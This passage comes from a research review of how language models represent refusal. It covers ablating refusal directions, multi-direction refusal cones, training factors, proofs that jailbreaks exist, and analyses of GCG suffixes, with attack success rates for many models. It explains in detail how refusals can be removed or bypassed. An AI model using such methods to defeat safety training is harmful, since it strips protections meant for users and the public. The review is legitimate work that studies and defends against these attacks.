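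Their search found several directions that nearly passed. Removing any one of them stopped refusals more often than removing a random direction, but each further direction worked less well. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference in means. Removing differences in means from several layers together did not bring a similar improvement.

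Wollschläger and colleagues' evidence is hard to reconcile with a single direction controlling refusal. Removing an independent direction stopped some refusals while the difference-in-means direction stayed about as strong as before. However, they trained all the directions on the same target answers, which they had generated with the help of the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

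### Better directions or more of them

Requiring directions to be perpendicular may also hide some of them. Piras, Mura and colleagues argue in *SOM Directions Are Better than One* (AAAI 2026) that refusal may have many closely related aspects whose directions point in similar ways. They fitted a self-organizing map, which is a grid of points that spreads out to cover the data, to the vectors for 4,000 harmful prompts. The grid had 16 points, and they subtracted the average harmless vector from each to get 16 directions. With only one point, the method gives the difference in means.

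An automated search, scored by a judge, then picked sets of two to seven directions whose removal produced the most harmful answers. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench for five of the eight models. The third column gives the rates for a single direction found with Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient descent method.

| Model | Difference in means | One direction from gradient descent | Two related directions | Best result with two to seven |
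|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 1.3% | 7.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.1% | 32.1% | 82.4% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.1% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.0% | 76.1% | 89.3% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9% | 91.8% | 93.1% | 96.3% |

The number of directions needed varies by model. In Gemma 2, a better single direction closes nearly the whole gap, so the difference in means was a poor choice of direction there. In Llama 3, adding a second direction gives the largest improvement, and Llama 2 seems to need several.

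The comparison also favours the larger sets. Piras and colleagues ran 128 or 512 trials to choose each set, whereas the difference in means comes from a formula. They also couldn't reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues reported for Llama 2 7B, so the 0% in the table may be too low. The method for finding directions can matter as much as their number. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, removing five directions from Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 96% of the time when the paper's own method found them and 72% when the cone method did. Removing only the difference in means succeeded 65% of the time.

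Removing more directions also deletes more of the model's information about a request. In Llama 2, removing seven directions cut the distance between the average vector for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones from 8.8 to 2.2. The model may then comply partly because its vectors no longer clearly separate the two kinds of request, which is a different failure from representing a request as harmful but not refusing it.

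Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) made the most recent attempt to count these directions in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They say that a behaviour needs t dimensions if control over it improves as one adds directions up to t and then levels off. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. One direction gave nearly all the available control over refusals of harmful requests, and different ways of computing it worked about equally well. Removing three or more directions made Qwen's answers less coherent.

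This seems to conflict with the results for Llama 3 8B in the table, but the models are not identical and the studies defined success differently. Wang and colleagues counted any coherent answer that did not refuse, while Piras and colleagues required a harmful one. A single direction might be enough to remove the refusal but not to get a harmful answer every time.

The number of directions needed also depends on the kind of refusal. When Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse every request, even five directions did not reliably control the resulting refusals, and removing the direction for harmful requests had little effect on those refusals. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that refusals of harmless requests spread over more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones. By contrast, *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al.,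 2025) reports that a direction computed in one language also works in others.

### Eleven kinds of refusal and one control

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concerned harm, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others concerned requests that were incomplete, had no definite answer, called for an ability the model lacks or treated the model as a person. The researchers computed each direction as a difference in means, using 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 that don't.

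In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly at right angles. Directions for harmful requests tended to be closer to each other than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

The team then added each direction while the model answered 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that it normally refused half of each. With any of the 11 directions at full strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of each set. This alone proves little, because any two interventions that make a model refuse everything will look the same. But Joad and colleagues also tried weaker settings, and refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together in much the same way for all the directions. A few cases did not fit this pattern, such as the direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no effect on Qwen 7B.

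The way the model refused depended on the direction. With the direction for requests that treat it as a person, the model stressed that it was not human, and with the direction for incomplete requests, it briefly expressed confusion.

Removing directions gave a less uniform result. The team measured how many previously refused harmful prompts each removal got past. In Gemma the 11 directions managed between 0% and 14%, and in Llama 3 between 14% and 39%. In Qwen they ranged from 1% to 74%. One direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds did much better, with 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama 3 and 87% in Qwen. (Elsewhere, Joad and colleagues report that removing the general safety direction suppresses most refusals of harmful requests, which is hard to square with these figures.)

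A simple model shows how directions can differ this much and still act as one control. Let each direction be a mixture of a shared core c and a part sᵢ that belongs only to that kind of refusal:

dᵢ = 0.71c + 0.71sᵢ

where c and all the sᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Any two of these directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.71², or 0.5, which is typical of the measured values. Adding any dᵢ pushes the model along c by 0.71 of the distance, so all 11 directions increase refusal about equally. The sᵢ parts might account for the differences in wording.

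Removing one dᵢ, however, deletes only half of the component along c, and the remaining half may be enough for the model to refuse. Averaging all 11 directions mostly cancels the sᵢ parts and leaves a direction close to c, so removing the average deletes 92% of the component along c. This account therefore predicts the two main results, which are that all the directions work when added but only their average works reliably when removed.

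Joad and colleagues found signs of such a core with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. A small set of features was active across different kinds of refusal, while many others appeared in only one or a few kinds and matched particular styles or subjects. Adding a direction built from just ten refusal features raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, while random features had a much weaker effect.

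This could also settle part of the dispute over how many directions control refusal. Many directions contain some of the core, so a search for directions that affect refusal will find many. The number of separate controls may be much smaller, though the independent directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that some models have more than one.

### How repeated openings concentrate refusal

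None of this explains why training would produce such a concentrated mechanism when harmful requests vary so much. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) attributes the concentration to the repetitive way that refusals begin. This theory links the shallow view to the view that few directions control refusal.

It relies on stable rank, which measures how many directions a set of vectors effectively occupies:

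stable rank = (sum of the squared lengths of all the vectors) / (largest sum of squared components along any one direction)

Ten vectors of length 1 that all point the same way have a stable rank of 10/10, or 1. If five of them point along one axis and five along another, the stable rank is 10/5, or 2.

The theory concerns the first token of a refusal in supervised fine-tuning. The last layer computes the logit of each token k by comparing the model's vector with a fixed vector wₖ for that token. If the desired first token is r and the model currently gives token k a probability of pₖ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's vector is

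g = (sum over all tokens k of pₖwₖ) − wᵣ

A training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the model's vector towards wᵣ and away from what the model would otherwise have produced. The wᵣ term is the same for every refusal that starts with the same token, while the other term varies from prompt to prompt. If nearly all refusals start with "I", nearly all the gradients share the wᵣ term and tend to point in similar directions.

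Labunets makes this exact for the training targets. Represent each refusal by a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the refusal's first token and a 0 everywhere else. For N refusals, the squared lengths add up to N. Lists for different first tokens are at right angles, so the direction with the largest sum is the one for the most common first token, and that sum is its count. Therefore

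stable rank = N / (count of the most common first token) = 1 / (its frequency)

Suppose a developer has 100 refusals. If they all begin with the same token, the stable rank is 1. If 90 begin with that token and the other ten each begin differently, there are 11 different openings, but the stable rank is only 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Four openings used 25 times each give a stable rank of 4. The stable rank depends on how common the most frequent opening is, so a few unusual refusals make little difference.

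Qi and colleagues found that nearly all of Llama 2 7B Chat's refusals start with "I". If the refusals in its training data also started that way, the stable rank of those training refusals was barely above 1.

The formula describes only the targets, so the gradients could behave differently. Each gradient also includes the model's predictions and changes as it passes back through the layers. Labunets proves a limit on that change for an idealised case where every prompt's gradient passes through the same matrix. If that matrix stretches some vectors at most κ times as much as others, the stable rank can change by at most a factor of κ². In a real transformer the matrix differs between prompts, so Labunets turns to measurement.

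### Testing varied openings

The experiments used OLMo 2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers. Labunets subtracted the average vector for harmless prompts from the vector for each harmful prompt. The average of these differences is the refusal direction. For sets of 60 prompts, the differences had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, which confirms that refusal was concentrated in a few directions.

Labunets then took one very small training step on each prompt and measured how the model's vector moved. Steps towards a refusal moved it, on average, along the refusal direction, while steps towards a compliant answer or random English words moved it the opposite way. The movements towards refusal had about the same stable rank as the refusal differences. But the match was only partial, since at layer 7, where removing the refusal direction worked well, the main axis of movement had an average cosine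 similarity of 0.56 with that direction.

Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from a set of 1 to 16 short phrases, each starting with a different token. Using more phrases spread the gradients over more directions, giving them a higher stable rank. This rank roughly doubled as the gradients passed back from layer 15 to layer 7, so the extra variety was not lost.

In the most direct test, Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions that it normally answers. For one copy, all the training refusals began with the same token. For the others, they began with 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens, each used equally often. Labunets trained each copy until it refused at least 60% of the questions, which made their refusal rates similar, and then removed the difference-in-means direction from each. The copies trained on more varied openings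 had a higher stable rank and lost fewer of their refusals.

Using harmless questions strengthens this design because the model did not refuse them beforehand, so the experiment could create a new refusal habit while changing only the wording of the refusals. An earlier comparison on real harmful prompts, without further training, pointed to the same conclusion. It is weaker evidence because Labunets got more varied openings by choosing different prompts, which may have differed in other respects.

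The evidence still comes from one model with 1 billion parameters and small sets of English prompts. Labunets computed each direction from the same prompts used to test it, which favours the attacker. The copies also needed different amounts of training to reach 60%, and at least two were most vulnerable during a short period of training, so timing might explain some of the difference. Labunets removed only one direction at a time, so an attacker who removed several, as Piras and colleagues did, might recover much of the loss. None of the experiments tested prompts found by search.

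Stable rank cannot be the whole explanation, even for this model. Labunets compared its released versions and found a working refusal direction after supervised fine-tuning. Removing that direction had a larger effect after DPO and reinforcement learning, although the stable rank had barely changed. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning and only the first token of the answer, so later training stages may strengthen the model's dependence on the direction in ways the theory doesn't cover.

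### Recognising harm and refusing

A difference in how a model represents harmful and harmless instructions could reflect its recognition of harm, its decision to refuse, or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two by examining the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, at the end of the chat format's closing tokens. They chose these positions because removing the closing tokens made models refuse much less, which suggests that refusal partly forms at those tokens.

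The model's mistakes, when it answers a harmful instruction or refuses a harmless one, are the informative cases. When the model answered a harmful instruction, its vector at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful instructions, but its vector at the end of the whole prompt resembled those for instructions it accepted. When it refused a harmless instruction, the first vector resembled those for other harmless instructions, and the second resembled those for instructions it refused. The first vector thus reflected whether the instruction was harmful, and the second reflected whether the model would refuse.

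Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first point and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either one made models refuse harmless instructions, so this test did not distinguish them. They then asked the model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

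The second result is less conclusive than the first. A reader of the researchers' online summary pointed out that "No" is not a refusal to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by producing words that express refusal, which can include "No". If so, the refusal direction might keep the answer at "No" whatever the model judged about harm. The harmfulness result doesn't have this problem, because the harmfulness direction changed the answer to one that a push towards refusal words would not produce.

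*HARC* (2026) also found distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that this barely changed the internal signal of harm. Similarly, Yong and Bach's reasoning models could still label requests unsafe while answering them. A detector based on the signal Zhao and colleagues studied flagged 75% of the persuasive jailbreak prompts that had worked on Qwen 2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content, flagged 17.8%.

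Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary between types of harm, while refusal directions are more consistent. One would expect this if a model learned about many kinds of harm in pretraining and then learned to respond to all of them with the same few opening words. Refusal would then be easier to disrupt than recognition of harm, because weakening the shared refusal signal could affect every type of harm at once.

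## The view that the weakness lies in the structure of the models

Some researchers argue that no training could completely fix the weakness, because part of it comes from how transformers are built or from learning a probability distribution over text. By contrast, if refusal depends on few internal directions because developers train on repetitive refusals, better training could fix the problem. The structural argument rests mainly on mathematical proofs, so its strength depends heavily on what each proof assumes. Most of the proofs show only that a successful input exists, not that a search using little compute will find it.

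### Refusal-escape directions

Zhao and colleagues' evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately suggests that an input could weaken refusal without affecting the model's recognition of harm. In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) formalize this possibility as a refusal-escape direction, a small change to a harmful input that moves the model from refusing towards answering without changing the harmful meaning that the model recognizes in it.

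Let X be the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, and let y be a direction in the model's final vectors that points from refusing to answering. Calculus gives the gradient g, which is the change to X that strengthens the answering signal fastest. Let U be the set of directions in which a small change to X alters the model's reading of the harmful meaning. The refusal-escape direction is then

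R = g − (the part of g that lies in U)

This is the same subtraction as in ablation, applied to a gradient at the input. Suppose the input had only two dimensions, the harmful meaning changed only along the first, and g were (5, 2). Then R would be (0, 2), and a step of 0.1 along the second dimension would raise the answering signal by 0.2 without changing the meaning. If g were (5, 0), R would be zero, and any small change that weakened refusal would also change the meaning.

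Chen and colleagues assume that a suitable U exists around every harmful input they consider. They also treat the prompt as if it could change smoothly, although an attacker can only swap whole tokens.

### Where the directions arise

To trace R to its origins, Chen and colleagues follow the harmful-meaning directions forward through the network and the answering direction y backward. At each step they separate the part of the backward signal that lies in the harmful-meaning directions from the rest. What is left over at the input is R, and it is an exact sum of contributions from five sources:

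R = S(normalization) + S(attention) + S(MLP) + S(residual addition) + S(terminal)

The terminal source is at the end of the network and is present whenever the final choice between answering and refusing depends on anything besides the model's representation of harm. The other four come from parts of each layer: the attention step, the MLP, the normalization that rescales vectors before each of those two steps, and the addition of their outputs to the residual stream. These parts can let a change that doesn't alter the harmful meaning affect how strongly that meaning drives refusal.

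The sum follows from the chain rule of calculus, so it holds for any transformer of this common design once U and y are given. It does not show that any contribution is large.

Training cannot simply switch off the normalization, residual and terminal sources. Each source is nonzero at nearly every input in a region of harmful inputs unless a precise geometric condition holds throughout that region. The attention steps and MLPs therefore have to remove R by satisfying those conditions, cancelling the contributions or blocking their path to the input. But the model also relies on them to produce useful answers.

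### When safety conflicts with usefulness

Chen and colleagues' main theorem makes this conflict precise. It uses a property of real-analytic functions, which are very smooth functions such as polynomials and exponentials. If two of these functions agree on a small patch, they agree everywhere in the connected region around it. So if the attention steps and MLPs remove R exactly for every input in a patch of harmful ones, that determines what they do for all other inputs in the region, including harmless ones. If useful answers to the harmless inputs require anything different, no setting of the weights can both remove R exactly on the patch and produce those answers.

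The trade-off therefore holds only if the relevant computations are real-analytic over one connected region that contains both harmful and harmless inputs, the removal is exact, and the two kinds of input require different behaviour from the attention steps and MLPs. Chen and colleagues think this last condition will usually hold, but they do not prove it for any actual model.

The result's main limitation is that it requires exactness. The function x²⁰ is not exactly zero on any interval, but it stays below 0.001 between x = 0 and x = 0.7 and reaches about a million at x = 2. Similarly, a model might keep its escape directions too weak to exploit near harmful inputs while behaving very differently near harmless ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that partial suppression may be enough in practice, but they do not determine how much it would reduce the model's usefulness.

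### Following a jailbreak from refusal to answer

Their experiments cover five open models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and five published attacks, including GCG and AutoDAN. For each combination of model and attack, they collected 100 pairs of prompts, each with a request the model refused and a jailbreak version it answered. They lined up the two prompts in each pair, filled the gaps with blank vectors, and moved in a straight line from one to the other. The points in between are blends of the two prompts' vectors and don't correspond to any text.

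The models often stopped refusing in the first half of this path, and the two Qwen models often did so within the first 5%. Llama and Gemma typically kept refusing until between 20% and 60% of the way along. This suggests that small changes near a harmful request disturb refusal more easily in Qwen. The judge checked only whether the model had refused, so some of the answers may have been harmless.

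At four points on each path, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the shift towards answering ran along the escape direction. The share was close to 100% for every model and attack, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because much of it follows from how they measured U. They had no independent measure of harmful meaning, so they assumed that the original prompt affected refusal only through its meaning. They set U to zero for tokens added to the prompt, so any effect of those tokens counts as escape. Three of the five attacks, including GCG and AutoDAN, kept the original request and only added text around it, so their share has to be about 100% whatever happens inside the model.

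The terminal source contributed most consistently, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence of a route to answering that bypasses the model's representation of harm. The result may also partly reflect their method, because they represented harmful meaning by a single direction, which can account for little of the variation in a space with thousands of dimensions. They leave for future work comparing successful jailbreaks with failed ones or with harmless rewordings, and testing whether weakening the escape directions prevents jailbreaks.

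### Behaviour that training makes rare

Other arguments ignore the parts of the network and treat the model only as a probability distribution. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write this distribution as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Safety training makes the weight α small, but a prompt can raise it again. The model's next words depend on the text so far, so a sentence that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ shifts weight towards P₋, as evidence shifts belief in Bayes' theorem.

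Suppose each sentence favours P₋ by a factor of e^β. After n sentences, the odds of bad behaviour have grown from about α to αe^(βn). The slides for *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* give the corresponding bound:

share of good responses < 1 / (1 + e^(βn − log(1/α)))

With β = 1 and an α of one in 1,000, the bound falls to 48% after seven sentences and 4% after ten. With an α of one in a million, the bound falls below 50% after 14 sentences, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer only doubles the length of the prompt needed.

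Almost any distribution can be split into better and worse parts, so describing a model as a mixture of the two assumes little. The strong assumption is that the two components stay distinguishable by at least β per sentence, on average, however much text has come before. They must also assign different probabilities to the user's text. If a chat model learned that a user's words are no evidence about how the model should behave, those words would shift the mixture weights much less.

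Under these assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that any behaviour with a probability above zero can return, and that picking the best-behaved of several answers does not guarantee safety. With a further assumption, they show that safety instructions placed before the conversation give only limited protection. The main theorem stops applying only if the behaviour is removed completely. In experiments on Llama models, they found preliminary signs that preference training makes bad behaviour more distinguishable. If so, training would raise β as it lowers α, and would lose part of its benefit.

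This mechanism is a natural explanation for why role-play and long conversations work as attacks, but a less obvious one for why scrambled letters do, since they are not especially typical of text that shows bad behavior.

### The argument of "Mission Impossible"

The usual training objective helps explain why harmful answers become rare instead of disappearing. It rewards good answers but penalises drift from the earlier version of the model. The ideal solution to this objective is

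new probability = old probability × e^(reward/λ) / Z

where λ is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With λ = 1, an answer whose reward is 10 points lower than another's becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to it. But if its probability started above zero, it stays above zero.

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue that the drift penalty keeps harmful answers available, and they try to prove that jailbreaks survive preference training. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on baking a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it. They assume the attacker can change only the query.

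They first show that pretraining teaches harmful behaviour if the data contain it, because a model that imitates the whole dataset well must also imitate its harmful part fairly well. The model's average error on harmful prompts is at most its overall error divided by the share of prompts that are harmful. For example, if the overall error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 5% of prompts are harmful, the error on harmful prompts is at most 0.2.

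For the argument about jailbreaks, they take one harmful concept and list its n possible answers. A model's behaviour is then a point in a space, given by n probabilities that add up to 1. With three possible answers, the space is a triangle. The harmful zone contains every point where harmful answers have a total probability of at least p, and a jailbreak is a query that moves the model into that zone. (An attacker there would need about 1/p samples to get one harmful answer.)

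The proof assumes that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, that safety training leaves the harmful ones among them, and that some query can move the model a distance ε towards the harmful zone. It then compares volumes. Suppose 100 of 1,001 possible answers are harmful, and p is 5%. The harmful zone fills almost the entire space, and less than a billionth of the volume is safe. The part that is out of an attacker's reach, more than ε from the harmful zone, is smaller still. The theorem states that a jailbreak exists with probability at least

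1 − γ × (share of the space that is out of reach)

where γ is the highest density of trained models anywhere in the out-of-reach part, relative to an even spread over the whole space.

Safety training, however, is meant to make γ enormous. If it put every model in the out-of-reach part, γ times that part's share would be at least 1, and the guaranteed probability would be zero. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their result requires training not to concentrate models in an extremely safe area. They expect this to hold because people cannot write enough safe answers to match the number of harmful ones. But the number of answers matters less than their probabilities. A model could give one stock refusal a probability of 99.9%, no matter how many harmful answers share the rest.

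The theorem's probability also refers to the models that training might produce, not to an attacker's attempts. A model could be 99% likely to have a jailbreak that a random search would find once in a billion tries.

Su and colleagues also tested a change to the drift penalty. For harmful prompts, they compared the responses of the model being trained with those the earlier version gives when the prompt includes a reminder to behave ethically. In a model trained with DPO, this reduced the average ASR over direct requests and ten attacks from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench, and from 28.4% to 20.9% on AdvBench. A general helpfulness score fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6. The improvement gives some support to their diagnosis, but most of the successful attacks still worked.

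### Jailbreaking as alignment to another goal

*Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics to the attacker. The attacker uses a language model to add text to the end of a harmful request, aiming to draw a harmful answer with text that still reads naturally. The formula above describes the ideal attacker if a reward for unsafe answers replaces the reward for good ones. Training such an attacker is slow. A faster approximation is to sample N continuations and keep the one that works best, a method that developers also use to make answers safer.

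Beetham and colleagues prove that the gap between this method and the ideal attacker is at most

KL / (N − 1)

where KL measures how far the ideal attacker's distribution is from that of the model writing the continuations. This looks like a limit on the cost of a jailbreak, because the gap shrinks as N grows. But the proof does not measure the gap in successful attacks. It first converts each continuation's reward into the logarithm of its rank among all the continuations the model might write. The best of 1,000 random draws will on average fall in about the top 0.1% of any population, even one in which every continuation fails. The theorem therefore guarantees a high rank, not a jailbreak.

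Their experiments used GPT-2, a small model released in 2019, to write the continuations. On 104 AdvBench requests, the average success rate over six target models was 33% with one continuation, 60% with ten and 79% with 100. GPT-2 wrote each continuation in under a tenth of a second, while GCG took 15 minutes to produce one string. Among larger targets, the attack with 100 continuations succeeded on 96% of requests to Llama 3.3 70B and 37% of requests to GPT-4.1. These figures probably overstate the harm, because the test looked for keywords in only the first 30 or so tokens of each answer. The theorem doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 was so much harder to break.

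To predict such differences, Beetham and colleagues define a model's safety net as the gap in unsafe reward between a fully unsafe model and the safe model after an ideal attack. They prove an upper limit on this gap, but a high limit doesn't guarantee protection, because the gap itself may still be small. In a rough test, they estimated the limit from how much ten continuations changed the likelihood of a compliant opening. Models with higher estimates were generally harder to break, with exceptions such as Pythia 7B.

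### From existence to cost

Every encrypted file has a key that opens it, but guessing a 128-bit key would take around 10³⁸ tries. Refusal could in principle be like this, with jailbreaks that certainly exist but would take too many tries to find.

A proof that jailbreaks exist does not show how many independent random tries it takes to find one, because that number depends on the share of inputs that work. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. If 10⁹⁷ of them are jailbreaks, a random search needs about 1,000 tries. If 10⁵⁰ are jailbreaks, there are still too many to count, but a random search needs about 10⁵⁰ tries.

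A local search can succeed with far fewer successful inputs if a score shows when it is getting closer. Escape directions might provide a path along which the score improves, but random steps would follow it slowly. In a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, a 20-token prompt has 81,920 dimensions. A random step typically moves about 0.35% of its length along a given direction, and the best of 10,000 random steps moves about 1.3%. Real edits to text are large jumps, so this arithmetic cannot predict their success. It does fit Biroli's finding that noise adjusted to lower the predicted barrier roughly tripled the rate of harmful answers, while random adjustments hardly changed it.

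Wolf and colleagues come closest to saying how much effort an attack takes, because their proof shows how to build the prompt and how long it has to be. An attacker who can produce text typical of the badly behaved component may need little search. Their formula gives no estimate for an attacker who scrambles letters, and it gives only an upper limit on what an attacker might need. A developer would want a minimum number of tries that holds for every method of attack, but none of these proofs provides one.

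Training can greatly change how much effort an attack takes, even when the model's structure stays the same. In Biroli's experiments, post-training cut Qwen2.5 7B's typical chance of a harmful answer from about half to about 1%. Circuit breaking also made Best-of-N much less successful. Structure cannot explain differences this large between models that share it, though it may explain why training never brings the chance of a harmful answer to exactly zero.

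## Whether the geometry of refusal explains success with prompts

Ablating a refusal direction stops many refusals, but it doesn't show whether a prompt can be worded to have a similar effect, or how common such wordings are.

The geometry of refusal can explain why prompts succeed only if three things are true. Some wordings must weaken the refusal signal enough to prevent a refusal. Successful wordings must weaken it more than failed ones. The weakening must also help cause the harmful answer, rather than just be a side effect of some other change, such as the model misreading the request. For random search to take little compute, random changes must also weaken the signal enough to prevent a refusal fairly often.

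### From a vector to a prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt puts a model in exactly the internal state that steering produces. Steering means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream or subtracting it. A model accepts a finite number of prompts, and each one produces a single vector at a given layer and position. The vectors that prompts can produce are therefore separate points, and a steered vector almost never matches one exactly.

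The proof treats the distance between a steered vector and another prompt's vector as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so unless it is zero for all weights, the set of weights that make it zero has probability zero. The result covers difference-in-means vectors. Even if someone chooses a steering vector so that the steered vector exactly matches another prompt's vector, the match almost surely ends at the next token.

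This result covers only exact matches, so it is weaker evidence about jailbreaks than it seems. A prompt would count as a failure to match even if its vector differed from the steered one only in the eighth decimal place. Mishra and colleagues leave close matches to future work. A jailbreak also doesn't have to match the steered vector, as long as its own vector no longer leads to a refusal.

Mishra and colleagues measured distance in three models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer. For each steered vector, they searched for the token whose natural vector was nearest. Those tokens mostly spelled out the original prompt, which the model refused as usual. The researchers also placed up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new one. With 32 or more examples, Llama 3.2 1B often stopped refusing, but its vectors were further from the steered ones than they had been without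 examples. They conclude that steering and prompting with examples work by different means.

The distance between vectors is a poor test of whether a prompt weakens refusal in the same way as steering, because it combines movement in every direction. Suppose the refusal direction runs along the first of two axes. Steering moves a request's vector from (8, 1) to (3, 1), while a jailbreak prompt moves it from (8, 1) to (3, 13). Both reduce the refusal component by 5, but the prompt leaves the vector 12 units from the steered one, farther than the 5 units that separated them originally. A better test would measure the component along the refusal direction separately.

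A comparison of two versions of Llama 3 8B is more informative. Mishra and colleagues sent each version 572 harmful requests, first unchanged, then with a small change that made the answer start with a compliant word, and finally with steering. The ordinary version complied with 3.8%, 92.8% and 99.0% of the requests in the three tests. The other version had undergone latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely while its internal vectors are under attack. It complied with none of the requests in the first two tests, but with 91% under steering. A model can therefore resist a change of wording that defeats its ordinary version and still stop refusing when someone alters its vectors. But the second test used only one fixed change, and a search over thousands of prompts might have found another that worked.

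Prompts also act less uniformly than steering. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that popular steering methods don't reproduce what prompts do inside a model, but come closer when the steering strength varies from token to token. With that adjustment, steering along a single direction could imitate many ordinary instructions, though not complex ones. The mismatch may therefore be partly due to how researchers apply directions, and prompts may still work through them.

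### A threshold model

A toy model shows how the number of refusal mechanisms could affect a search. It is only an illustration. Suppose a model gives every prompt a refusal score and refuses if the score is above a threshold. Random changes to a request shift its score by amounts that follow a normal distribution, and the request starts three standard deviations above the threshold. A single change then succeeds with probability 0.00135, and 1,000 tries succeed with probability

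1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 74%

Now suppose the model has two scores and refuses if either is above its threshold. Both have to fall by three standard deviations on the same try. If they vary independently, the probability is 0.00135², or about 1.8 in a million. The expected number of tries rises from 741 to about 550,000.

Most of that gain disappears if the scores tend to fall together:

| Correlation between the two scores | Chance of success per try | Expected tries | Success within 1,000 tries |
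|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000018 | 549,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.000082 | 12,000 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 0.00023 | 4,300 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 0.00061 | 1,600 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.00135 | 741 | 74% |

The rare changes that lower one score enough tend to lower the other as well. At a correlation of 0.5, a change that gets the first score below its threshold lowers the second by about 1.6 standard deviations on average, more than half the distance to its threshold.

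A few independent scores can slow random search more than many correlated ones. With ten scores, each correlated at 0.9 with every other, the expected number of tries is about 6,600. Two independent scores would require about 80 times as many. Knowing that a refusal cone has five dimensions therefore doesn't help much in predicting how hard a model is to search, unless random changes affect those dimensions separately.

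The scores could easily be correlated in a real model, because every refusal mechanism may depend on the model first recognising that a request is harmful. Suppose two scores are otherwise independent, but one random change in 1,000 garbles the request so badly that the model misses the harm and both scores drop sharply. The expected number of tries then falls from 550,000 to about 1,000. A third or fourth mechanism that depends on the same recognition would add almost nothing to that number.

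In this model, crossing a single threshold 4.6 standard deviations away takes about as many tries as crossing two independent thresholds at once that are each three away. We therefore can't tell one strong mechanism from two weaker ones using only the probability of success per attempt. The exact numbers also depend on the far tail of the normal distribution, and real edits may produce extreme shifts more often than that distribution predicts.

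### Ten thousand suffixes

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested whether successful prompts weaken the refusal direction. They used GCG to find suffixes, strings of tokens appended to a request. For Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B, they produced 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 per model. For Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B, they took one suffix per request from a public archive. They then tried the suffixes on requests GCG had not optimised them for.

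For each pair of request and suffix, the team measured how much the suffix reduces the vector's component along the refusal direction (the push) and how far it moves the vector at right angles to that direction (the sideways shift). For example, if the first coordinate is the component along the refusal direction, a suffix that moves a vector from (8, 1) to (3, 13) has a push of 5 and a sideways shift of 12.

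The table shows how the odds of success change when either measure rises by one standard deviation. A value of 2 means the odds double. The joint fit also includes the request's starting component along the refusal direction and the interactions between the measures.

| Model | Push alone | Sideways shift alone | Push, joint fit | Sideways shift, joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.4 | 2.6 | 11.7 | 1.2 |
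| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.95 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

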